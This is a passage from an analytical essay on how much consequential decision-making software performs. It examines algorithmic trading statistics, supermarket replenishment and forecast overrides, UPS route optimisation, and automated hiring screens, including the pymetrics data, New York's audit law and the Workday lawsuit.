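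India's National Stock Exchange defines automated trading as software that generates orders without manual entry once specified conditions are met. Its exchange-wide data show that algorithms made 57% of trades in ordinary shares in April 2025, up from less than half two years earlier, according to Outlook Business' *Algos Have Rewritten the Script for Trading in India*. Business Standard gives about 54% by value at the end of February 2025. The share for derivatives is nearly two-thirds, according to Businessline's *Algorithmic trading market to reach $1.55 billion by 2033* (2026). These figures don't show how many of the investments software chose, because the exchange's definition covers both a market maker's quotes and the small orders into which a pension fund's large order is split.

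Every trade has two sides. If software places the orders on 70% of the sides, it is involved in 70% to 100% of trades, depending on how often programs trade with each other. Beason and Wahal mention estimates that large institutions generate over 80% of trading volume, which seems to conflict with high-frequency firms generating half. The two figures could both be right if each counts every trade with that type of firm on at least one side.

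### One day, three answers

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe a single day in a small market, with value counted on both sides of each trade. A portfolio choice is one decision to buy or sell a specific amount of a particular investment.

| Source of the orders (invented) | Orders | Value traded | Portfolio choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-making programs | 50,000 | $3.0bn | 0 |
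| Algorithms executing managers' choices | 32,000 | $2.4bn | 400 |
| Algorithms executing a model's choices | 8,000 | $0.6bn | 100 |
| Traders entering managers' orders by hand | 10,000 | $4.0bn | 500 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | $10.0bn | 1,000 |
| **Automated share** | 90% | 60% | 10% |

Software generated 90,000 of the 100,000 orders and accounted for $6 billion of the $10 billion traded, but it made only 100 of the 1,000 portfolio choices. The market-making programs generated half the orders but made no portfolio choices, because their owners don't want to hold the shares for long.

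The last column is the most relevant to a count of consequential decisions, because a child order for a few thousand dollars hardly commits substantial resources, while the decision behind it may. That column also has the least data. The real share could be far from 10%, since Kolanovic attributed only a tenth of trading volume to human stock pickers.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much consequential decision making software performs, because it gives the most weight to whoever trades most often. A market maker that buys and resells $10 million of shares 100 times in a day adds as much to total purchases as a pension fund that buys $1 billion of shares once and keeps them for ten years.

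### Index funds

Kolanovic's 60% includes both index funds and quantitative funds, though software does very different work in each. A quantitative fund's model may forecast which shares will rise and buy those. An index fund holds the shares in an index such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to each company's market value. When a company joins the index, the fund buys its shares and can work out how many with simple arithmetic, which makes this a programmed decision in Herbert Simon's terms.

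As with the cut-off score for loans, the software's influence can be close to 1 even when most of the judgment comes from people, here those who wrote the index's rules and the investors who chose the fund. A count should therefore show index funds separately. Suppose 200 of the 400 managers' choices in the second row of the table came from index funds. Counting those as software's decisions would raise its share of portfolio choices from 10% to 30%, even though no program had evaluated any company.

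### A count that regulators could make

European regulators already collect records that distinguish choosing an investment from executing the trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires an investment firm that reports a trade to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and, separately, the person or algorithm responsible for execution. ESMA's reporting guidelines (2016) give each its own field.

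A regulator could use the two fields to sort trades into four groups, according to whether a person or an algorithm filled each role. This would be much more informative than another estimate of high-frequency trading. But when a person and an algorithm share the execution, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. And when a client makes the investment decision, the broker's report doesn't show whether the client used a model, so the count would work best for firms that manage other people's money or trade with their own.

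### AI agents in markets

The algorithms in these figures mostly follow instructions about price, volume and time. Regulators have begun to ask what would happen if AI agents made broader trading decisions. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee listed greater use of AI in financial markets among four areas to monitor. In February 2026 ESMA published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading for national regulators, with a section on AI (ESMA, 2026).

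In a letter to Parliament in April 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would endanger the whole system, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee has asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The letter gives no figure for the amount of trading that agents do.

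One concern is herding, in which many agents sell at the same time and worsen a fall in prices. The Bank is working with regulators abroad on simulations of when this might happen. Older algorithms raise a similar worry. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might worsen periods of stress. A count of automated trades can't detect this risk, because it doesn't distinguish 50 funds using 50 different models from 50 funds using the same one.

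The usual figures could also fail to show a shift in who chooses the investments. Suppose AI agents took over the 400 choices in the invented market that managers now make and algorithms execute. Software's share of portfolio choices would rise from 10% to 50%, but its share of orders would stay at 90% and its share of value at 60%, because algorithms were already placing those orders.

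## Stock, routing and delivery

Supermarkets often use software to work out how much of each product to order, and an employee then confirms or changes the number. Ordering systems can store both the software's figure and the employee's, so there is good evidence on how often employees change the software's figure and whether the changes help. It is much harder to find out how many orders go through without anyone checking them.

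### From forecast to order

A *replenishment system* is software that calculates what a shop needs to reorder. Suppose the system prepares an order for chilled lasagnes on Monday. The delivery arrives on Wednesday and the next one can't arrive until Friday, so the lasagnes in the shop and on their way have to last four days.

The system uses past sales to forecast demand, say ten lasagnes a day, or 40 over the four days. It adds *safety stock*, extra stock in case demand is higher than the forecast. The right amount depends on costs. If a missed sale loses £1.80 of profit and an unneeded lasagne costs an average of 20p in storage and waste, the shop should aim for a 1.80 / (1.80 + 0.20) = 90% chance of not running out. If forecast errors over the four days follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6, the shop needs 1.28 × 6 ≈ 8 extra lasagnes.

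With 15 on the shelf and 12 due from an earlier order, the shop needs

40 + 8 − 15 − 12 = 21,

which the system rounds up to four cases, or 24. A person can intervene at any step:

| Step | Result | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of products | The shop stocks lasagne | A buyer drops it |
| Forecast | 40 | A planner raises it because of a promotion |
| Safety stock | 8 | A manager changes the assumed cost of waste |
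| Stock count | 15 | An employee corrects it after finding damaged packs |
| Order | 24 | An employee cuts it to 18 |

A change at one step may make no difference at the next. Any forecast from 38 to 43 leads to the same order of four cases, so a planner who raises the forecast from 40 to 42 has overridden the software without affecting the order.

### Planners and forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that people at four British-based companies adjusted 75% of forecasts on average. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from the companies and sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes.

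The companies behind that average varied widely. The food manufacturer's staff adjusted 91% of their forecasts, while the retailer's adjusted about 8%. Even if the other two companies had adjusted every forecast, a simple average of the four would fall just short of 75%, so the figure must come from weighting the companies differently or leaving the retailer out. The retailer produced over 26,000 forecasts a week, so counting every forecast equally over a normal week could give a far lower share.

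The retailer had four forecasters, so each was responsible for about 6,500 forecasts a week. Spending a full 40-hour week on them would have allowed 22 seconds for each. Most of the 92% that nobody changed probably went through without anyone considering them.

At the other three companies, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because people made them only when they had a good reason. Small ones mostly wasted time, and Fildes and Goodwin suspected that some forecasters made them to show that they were still doing their job. Lowering a forecast helped more than raising it, and over a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

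The retailer's forecasters were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than how much the shops were likely to sell. This made their upward adjustments look very inaccurate, with the average error rising from 32% to 65%. In the lasagne example, they raised the forecast from 40 to 48 by hand. A system that then added safety stock would count it twice.

Planners did no better in later data. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, and there was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked.

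### Shop staff and orders

Shop staff may know more about local demand than planners at head office do. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines an upmarket European chain. In each shop, one employee per product group confirms or changes every proposed order. The main data cover packaged meat and ready meals in three shops over 12 weeks.

The system proposed an order 11,343 times. Staff left 79% of these proposals unchanged, cut 16% and raised 6%. But the data contain 20,787 ordering decisions, because on many days the system proposed ordering nothing. Cuts made up 9% of all decisions. If staff also ordered nothing on those days, they agreed with the system in 88% of all decisions. No order was fully automated, because an employee had to confirm each one.

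The 79% agreement rate on order quantities is better evidence of deference than the 91% rate for American mortgages. A program could match most mortgage decisions by approving everyone, whereas a rule such as "always order 12" would probably match far fewer of these orders. The 79% rate still doesn't prove deference, because having to order whole cases can leave only a few sensible quantities, and an experienced employee might have chosen the same one as the software without seeing its recommendation.

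Some of the cuts were mistakes. Staff cut 21% of proposals for products that had run out in the previous week, compared with 15% for other products. This seems backwards, since the shop might want to order more of a product that has just run out. The paper tests one explanation, *censorship bias*, which means treating sales as if they were demand even though an empty shelf had limited them. Suppose the shop sells 20 lasagnes by Tuesday evening and then has none until Friday. The software projects the earlier rate of ten a day over the missing days, but an employee who sees sales of 20 may think an order for 40 is far too large.

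Part of the six-point gap had other causes, such as proposals being large compared with past orders. After adjusting for these, a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 points. The model predicts that a cut leads to a stockout 37% of the time if the product has recently run out, and 15% of the time if it hasn't.

The researchers then used data from two more of the chain's shops to simulate a rule that blocked cuts after a recent stockout. Staff there had made 842 cuts, and 154 of them preceded a stockout. The rule would have blocked 128 cuts and prevented 51 of the stockouts, and its estimated benefit was about four times its cost. Blocking every below-average cut would have prevented more than twice as many stockouts, but the extra stock would have cost more than it earned, so most of the small cuts were probably worth allowing.

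Staff may also be pursuing a goal that the software does not account for. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) covers 19,417 combinations of product and shop at a supermarket chain. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. These overrides improved on the system's orders, because the system did not account for the work of handling deliveries and filling shelves. A rule that imitated the managers did better still, spreading the work more evenly with a similar amount of stock. If the chain adopted this rule, overrides would probably fall simply because the software would already be making the managers' adjustments.

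### When buyers can overrule the software

An experiment at an American car-parts retailer shows the costs of overriding software most clearly. The software recommended removing slow-selling parts from particular stores, but the retailer's buyers could keep them. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) reports that the buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering over 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

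Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. For new products, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University. Software has little sales history for a new part, while a buyer can ask the manufacturer how the part is selling to dealerships. Most parts in the trial were not new, so the losses outweighed the gains.

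A later experiment at a spare-parts chain let buyers intervene earlier, by changing the demand forecast that an algorithm then used to set stock levels. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

The results may mean that people should supply information about demand and leave the stock calculation to software, but the experiments also involved different decisions, one about removing products and the other about forecasting demand. In both, human input was especially valuable for new products.

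The later experiment also helps explain when an adjustment improves accuracy. If ε is the error in the software's forecast and η is the buyer's change to it, the variance of the new error is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

The buyers' changes add variance, Var(η), so they reduce the total only if they offset enough of the software's errors. Kesavan and colleagues calculated that the changes added about 2,361 to the variance, while the last term, which reflects this offsetting, subtracted about 4,130. The buyers therefore reduced the noise in the forecasts, but they would have increased it if the last term had been half as large.

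The 24 buyers overrode the forecast for about 80% of established products, but most of these changes did little for profit. The 20% of products with the highest total margins accounted for roughly 97% of the profit gain, and the overrides reduced profit for some low-margin products.

Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran another retail experiment and found that people added most to forecasts with long horizons and low uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the results for new products, which are presumably hard to predict. Both findings could hold if people add most when they have information the software lacks. A buyer may have learned a good deal about a new brake part from the manufacturer, but has no way to learn about random swings in demand in advance.

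The buyers' override rate was 80%, but when they changed the forecast for an established product, the average change was 13% to 17%, so most of the final number still came from the software. A buyer who always adds 10% to the software's forecast has an override rate of 100%, yet if the software's forecast doubles, so does hers. An override rate above half limits the software's influence to less than 0.5 for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to remove a part, but not for a quantity.

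### UPS's delivery routes

Deliveries are even harder to measure, because a route is a long sequence that the driver can change at any point. A van with only ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders.

The American parcel company UPS uses a system called ORION to choose delivery routes. It cost over $295 million to build and deploy, and the company expected it to save $300–400 million a year, according to its employees Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. The system produced an optimised route every day for each of 55,000 American drivers. It also kept routes as consistent from day to day as UPS wanted. Someone at UPS had to decide how much that consistency was worth, because it may mean passing over a shorter route that is unfamiliar.

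The savings figure of $300–400 million comes from UPS, and so do the numbers it seems to be based on. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis of UPS said that cutting one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year. Dataversity reports that ORion typically saves six to eight miles per driver. Multiplying the two gives exactly $300–400 million, so these numbers are probably part of the same estimate and not independent support for it.

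UPS doesn't require drivers to follow every route exactly. Chuck Holland, also of UPS, told Dataversity that some drivers still beat the algorithm, and that the company encourages them to do what they think is right when the algorithm falls short. Permission to depart from a route doesn't show how often drivers do so, and even with a complete record of their journeys, the answer would depend on whether routes or stops were counted. A driver with 120 stops who made one delivery early because a shop closed at noon, and otherwise followed the plan, would have overridden her route but followed 119 of 120 recommendations.

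UPS could measure ORION's influence without having to delay any parcels. When two quite different routes are almost equally short, the company could randomly choose which one to show each driver and then compare the streets the drivers take. This would be like the university admissions experiment with two equally accurate scores.

UPS later announced that ORION, by then covering more than 66,000 routes, would update them during the day as traffic and orders changed. Counting every update would inflate the total, as with the benefits office's monthly reviews. Ten updates per route would raise the daily count of outputs from 66,000 to 660,000 for the same number of vans. The routes also shape the drivers' working day, which falls under algorithmic management.

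### Orders that nobody touches

Software covered all or nearly all of the forecasts and orders in these studies because the researchers chose companies that used it, so the studies can't show how common such software is among retailers in general. They also don't give an industry-wide rate of full automation, and the most detailed study covers a chain where that rate was zero by design.

| Setting (year of publication) | What people could change | How often they did |
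|---|---|---|
| Food manufacturer (2007) | Forecast | 91% |
| National retailer (2007) | Forecast | About 8% |
| Car-parts retailer (2020) | Removal of a product | Over 50% |
| Spare-parts chain (2025) | Forecast, established products | About 80% |
| European supermarket chain (undated) | Proposed order | 21% |

Software companies describe much more automation, at least as a goal. RELEX Solutions, which sells replenishment software, advises retailers to have senior staff concentrate on new products, promotions and large orders, and to automate reordering for most other products. Elsewhere, the company says that ordering fresh food at many retailers still depends on manual counts and individual judgement. Both accounts are plausible, but the company has an interest in each, because successful automation advertises its product and retailers that order manually are potential customers.

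If retailers follow this advice, the automated share will be much larger by number of orders than by value. Suppose a shop's software places 9,500 orders of £50 each without staff involvement, while staff handle 500 orders of £2,000 each. The automatic orders make up 95% of all orders but only 32% of the money spent.

Official retail statistics generally record sales and the value of stock, but not how many orders a shop placed or whether a person approved them. Surveys of AI adoption count firms rather than orders, and might miss older replenishment software. Many retailers could supply these figures from their ordering systems, but unlike American mortgage lenders, they don't have to report what their software recommended.

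### Can a lasagne order be consequential?

An order for 24 lasagnes is a small commitment of resources, but a large chain's orders can add up to a substantial one. Suppose a chain has 500 shops, each with 10,000 products, and considers reordering each product 2.5 times a week, the average in the European supermarket study. It would make 12.5 million ordering decisions a week. If the average order were £20, counting each decision not to order as £0, the chain would commit £250 million a week.

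The orders matter as a group to the extent that one mistake can affect them all. One program makes all the chain's calculations, and if it orders 10% too little in every shop, the chain is £25 million short of stock in a week. If 500 employees misjudged demand independently, many of their errors would cancel out. A large total is not enough to make the orders consequential, because shoppers' decisions to buy a lasagne also add up to a large sum, and few people would call each of them consequential.

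A manager's choice of settings can be consequential for the same reason. Raising the target chance of not running out from 90% to 95% increases the safety stock of lasagne from eight to about ten. If all the chain's products were similar and cost £2 each, this change would add £20 million of stock. Someone counting orders would attribute the extra stock to software, although a person had decided on it.

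Some orders are consequential even when they cost very little. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* notes that running out can matter more for spare parts and medical supplies than in supermarkets, where shoppers can often find a substitute. If a pharmacy's system orders too few of a particular inhaler, a patient may have to go without it, so a £10 order can affect access to care. The pharmacy may have no record of that patient. Its sales figures would show only that it sold no inhalers that day, and an employee checking the next order could easily conclude that nobody had wanted one.

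## Hiring

Employers turn down almost everyone who applies for a job, whereas lenders approve about nine in ten American mortgage applications. Google received more than 3 million applications for about 20,000 roles in 2024, according to Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, so fewer than 1 in 100 can have succeeded. Because most hiring decisions are rejections, software could make most of an employer's decisions about applicants even if a person made every offer.

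### From advert to offer

Software can be used at every stage before a job offer. It may determine who sees the advert, or which past applicants are shown to a recruiter. Applicants may then have to answer knockout questions, such as whether they have a driving licence or the right to work in the country, and a disqualifying answer ends the application.

The software may also filter CVs. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman et al., 2021) reports that, at least for jobs that don't need a degree, 48% of employers that screened candidates with a recruitment system used it to filter out people with an employment gap of more than six months. The recruiter never sees these applications, even if the gap was due to a difficult pregnancy or a sick husband.

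Next, software may rank the remaining applicants by experience or by keywords in their CVs, and some employers add an online test or an interview with an AI system. People then usually interview a shortlist and choose whom to hire. In 2024 no vendor seemed to offer a tool that replaced human discretion in the whole process, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's hiring law.

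Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job, and the recruiter has time to read 150 CVs:

| Stage (invented numbers) | Applicants at the start | Turned down by software | Turned down by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout questions | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Ranking, then reading the top 150 | 700 | 550 | 90 |
| Online test, then choosing a shortlist | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Interview | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | | 875 | 124 |

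Software accounts for 875 of the 999 rejections (88%) and none of the offers. However, 550 of those rejections are debatable, because the recruiter decided to stop at 150 applicants and the software chose which 150. When the job is filled, she may close the vacancy and send all 550 a rejection email with one click. If that click counts as a person acting, software alone made only 325 of the rejections (33%).

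The software's influence depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Moving an applicant from 400th place to 100th guarantees that the recruiter will read her CV, so the ranking has an influence of 1 on that outcome. But it raises her chance of getting the job only from zero to about 1 in 150, an influence of less than 0.01. The agreement rate is even less useful here than in lending, because a program that rejected everyone would match the final outcome for 999 of the 1,000 applicants. The most informative outcome to measure is probably whether a person ever considers the application.

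Most rejections seem to come early. Fuller and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Britain and Germany who were or had been out of work or working fewer hours than they wanted. On average, they had applied for 25 jobs in five years, advanced to a further round for five and received 1.7 offers, so about 86% of their unsuccessful applications ended before any further round. Employers use screening software at these early stages, but the survey can't show whether software or a recruiter rejected the applicants.

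### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on how often software turns people down comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the employers were large, and most of the jobs were white-collar.

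Each applicant played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees in the job being filled played the games from how random people in pymetrics' database played them. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and anyone below 0.5 got the label "do not recommend". Employers shaped the model mainly by choosing which employees to train it on.

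Coverage is 100% because the data contain only applications that pymetrics scored. On average, the software did not recommend 41.8% of them, which would be about 1.75 million applications. However, the paper also describes the recommended 58.2% as an average per position. That average gives a job with 100 applicants as much weight as one with 10,000, so the share of all applications that were not recommended could be somewhat different.

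To treat these as automated rejections, Bommasani and colleagues have to assume that employers turned the applicants down without looking at them. The data end with the recommendation and don't show whom the employers interviewed or hired. They make this assumption because the average position received 2,404 applications, which they consider too many for people to review.

This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to many of the applicants the software did recommend. At two minutes each, reading all 2,404 applications would take 80 hours, and reading only the recommended 58.2% would still take 47 hours. A recruiter who wouldn't get through all of them might not get through the recommended ones either, so the share of applicants nobody considered could be well above 41.8%.

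It could also be lower. The mean of 2,404 can be raised a lot by a few vacancies with very large numbers of applicants, and an employer with 80 applicants could read every application. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller pools, in which applicants ranked in the bottom half were still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the time.

Employers also used the scores in different ways. Some split the recommended group in two to make a red, yellow and green system, and others used five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that finer divisions among recommended applicants don't affect their analysis of rejections. That is right for the three-colour system, but an employer that used five tiers may have set its cutoff somewhere other than 0.5. The 41.8% is therefore an estimate of full automation only if employers treated "do not recommend" as final.

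There is no estimate of how much the software influences hiring decisions. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the paper contains no causal evidence. She advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. An employer that also hid those applicants' scores from its recruiters would learn how many of the people its software rejects would otherwise have got an interview.

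One field experiment randomly assigned applicants to two groups to test an AI interviewer built by the company micro1. In one group, software ranked the CVs and recruiters chose from the top of the list. In the other, applicants had an AI interview first, and only the best performers went on to a human interview. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) reports that 53% of the candidates selected by AI interview passed the human interview, compared with 29% of those selected through CV ranking. The choice of software evidently affected who reached the human interview, but because software screened both groups, the experiment can't show whom recruiters would have picked without it.

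The overall average in the pymetrics data also hides disparities in particular jobs. American regulators may investigate when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group wherever they fell short, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

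### Rejected everywhere

An applicant rejected by one employer has less reason to hope for a different result from the next if both buy their screening software from the same company. Among people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them. The figure was 4% among those who applied to ten.

Even if every position had independently rejected half its applicants, only about 6% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, and 0.1% of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate instead and found that, however many positions people applied to, more were rejected from all of them than expected by chance.

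Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who applied for ten jobs in that time could get ten recommendations based on largely the same results. In a few cases the model was also the same, because 42 models served more than one company. A count of applications treats these as ten decisions, which makes sense for the applicant, who loses ten chances, but they might involve little more than one separate judgement.

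Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the number expected by chance. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because those researchers designed the CVs to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten recruiters working separately might all turn down the same weak candidate. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of ability, so they can't show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

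The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to jobs related to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

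### Where "over 90% of employers" comes from

Bommasani and colleagues begin their paper by claiming that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They cite *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. In Smith's interview, however, Rishi Bommasani credits the World Economic Forum. The Forum's 2025 article makes the claim without naming a source. The figure may have come from *Hidden Workers*, which the Forum covered in 2021.

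*Hidden Workers* draws on a January and February 2020 survey of 2,275 senior leaders, from chief executives to senior managers responsible for hiring, at organisations with at least 50 employees. Only 760 were in the United States, and the rest were in Britain and Germany. Most firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the survey excluded them.

Of the employers surveyed, 63% used a recruitment management system, software that helps recruiters find, score and schedule candidates. According to the report, 94% of employers used "their" system to initially filter or rank candidates for middle-skilled jobs, and 92% did so for high-skilled jobs. These must be percentages of the employers that had a system, since only 63% of all those surveyed used one.

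Multiplying the two gives about 59% of employers across the three countries. In the United States, where 75% had a system, the share would be about 70%, if American users were as likely as the others to filter or rank with it. This is still a large majority, but the claim has changed a good deal since the survey:

| Source | Who the 90% are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller and colleagues | Employers with a recruitment system, in three countries | Filter or rank candidates with it |
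| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Employers | Filter or rank with "some form of automated system" |
| Bommasani and colleagues | US employers | Screen or rank with hiring algorithms |
| Stanford | Employers | Use AI "to some extent in hiring" |

In the original, an employer could count as using a system just by filtering out applicants without a welding certificate for one type of job, even if the filter involved no AI. The 70% figure is also a share of employers, not of applications. Larger employers were somewhat more likely to have a system, and they presumably receive more applications, so software could well cover more than 70% of applications.

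The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021) takes another misleading number from the same report, saying that automated systems are stopping an estimated 27 million people from finding full-time work. Fuller and colleagues did estimate that the United States had 27.4 million "hidden workers", but 17.2 million of those were part-time workers and 9 million were outside the workforce. They based the estimate on government employment data and assumptions about who might work full-time in better circumstances, without using any data on rejected applications.

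*Hidden Workers* reports only executives' guesses about the share of candidates that software removes. Of the business leaders surveyed, 78% estimated that filtering eliminated at least half the candidates for middle-skilled jobs. By contrast, in a more recent survey by the careers site MyPerfectResume, described in CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 65% of hiring managers said AI rejected applicants before any human review, but only 14% said it rejected more than half.

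The earlier question covered any kind of filter and the later one was about AI, so the gap doesn't mean that employers have stopped filtering. A knockout question about driving licences, for example, might count in the earlier survey but not in the later one. It is also unlikely that many respondents had looked up the number.

### New York's attempt to make employers disclose

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must have each tool independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that the tool is being used. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of unlawful use. In principle, anyone could find out how many employers use such tools by counting the published summaries.

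*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The employers were chosen mainly because they hired Cornell University graduates or offered popular internships. After checks and follow-up emails, the total was 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

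Under the law, each employer judges whether its own tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. So even if the 90% claim were true, it would not show that nearly all these employers were breaking the law.

An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and education 30% each, needs an audit. It wouldn't need one if it changed the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for experience and 33% for education, even though it would be using the same software on the same applicants and most of them would probably get the same result. Outsiders can't see the weights, and an employer whose recruiters form an overall impression may not have any.

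When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, because of the law. A missing audit can therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, hasn't heard of the law, or has an audit it prefers not to publish. *Null Compliance* concludes that the denominator is impossible to know. The 18 audits give a rough minimum for how many of these employers used scoring software somewhere, but the law provides no way to estimate a maximum.

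Employers have a reason to keep unfavourable audits private, because applicants could use them as evidence in a discrimination case. Of the 386 selection-rate comparisons in the published audits, only nine fell below the four-fifths mark. In a related study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same set. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible.

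Those numbers show that the city checked poorly, but they don't measure how many employers use the software. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, officials had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI.

A law better suited to counting would require every large employer to file a return, including those that consider themselves exempt. The return could state how many applications the employer scored with software and how many it rejected before anyone opened them.

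### Workday in court

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose records that they would never publish. In the simplest cases there is little to measure, because anyone could read the rule in the program. *Null Compliance* mentions one such case, a 2023 settlement with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission over a system that automatically screened out all older applicants.

The case against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, is far larger and harder to interpret. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (background in WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

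The court's ruling in May 2025 cited Workday's own statement that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software tools during the period at issue. The figure doesn't show how many of those rejections the software decided. Employers use Workday's software to manage applications as well as to score them, so the total can include candidates whose CVs a recruiter read carefully before clicking "reject".

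On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company's description of itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It also says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, which compare CVs with job postings, measure how well applications match and find past applicants for recruiters.

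The judge has not yet ruled on these requests. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If Workday wins on the age claim, the 15,000 people would have to sue individually.

Part of the dispute is over who belongs to the age group. Members must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI, and the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. Settling this would require finding out which vacancies had the features switched on and which applications they scored. Counting automated rejections would also require checking how many of those applications a recruiter ever opened.

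## Managing people at work

An employer decides once whether to hire someone, then decides every working day what that person does. *Algorithmic management* is software that instructs, schedules, monitors, evaluates, rewards or dismisses workers, wholly or partly in place of a manager. Two surveys from 2024 put the share of German companies that use it at 16.5% and at 78%, but neither figure shows what share of management decisions the software makes.

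### A courier and a shop assistant

The term "algorithmic management" dates from 2015, when researchers used it to explain how ride-hailing apps oversee drivers without employing them (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*). Food delivery works similarly. When a customer orders a meal, software picks a courier, calculates a fee and sends her an offer. If she declines, it offers the job to another courier. The app tracks her location, the customer rates her, and another program may check her account for signs of fraud. If it finds any, the platform can suspend her account, and she can't earn money there until it lifts the suspension.

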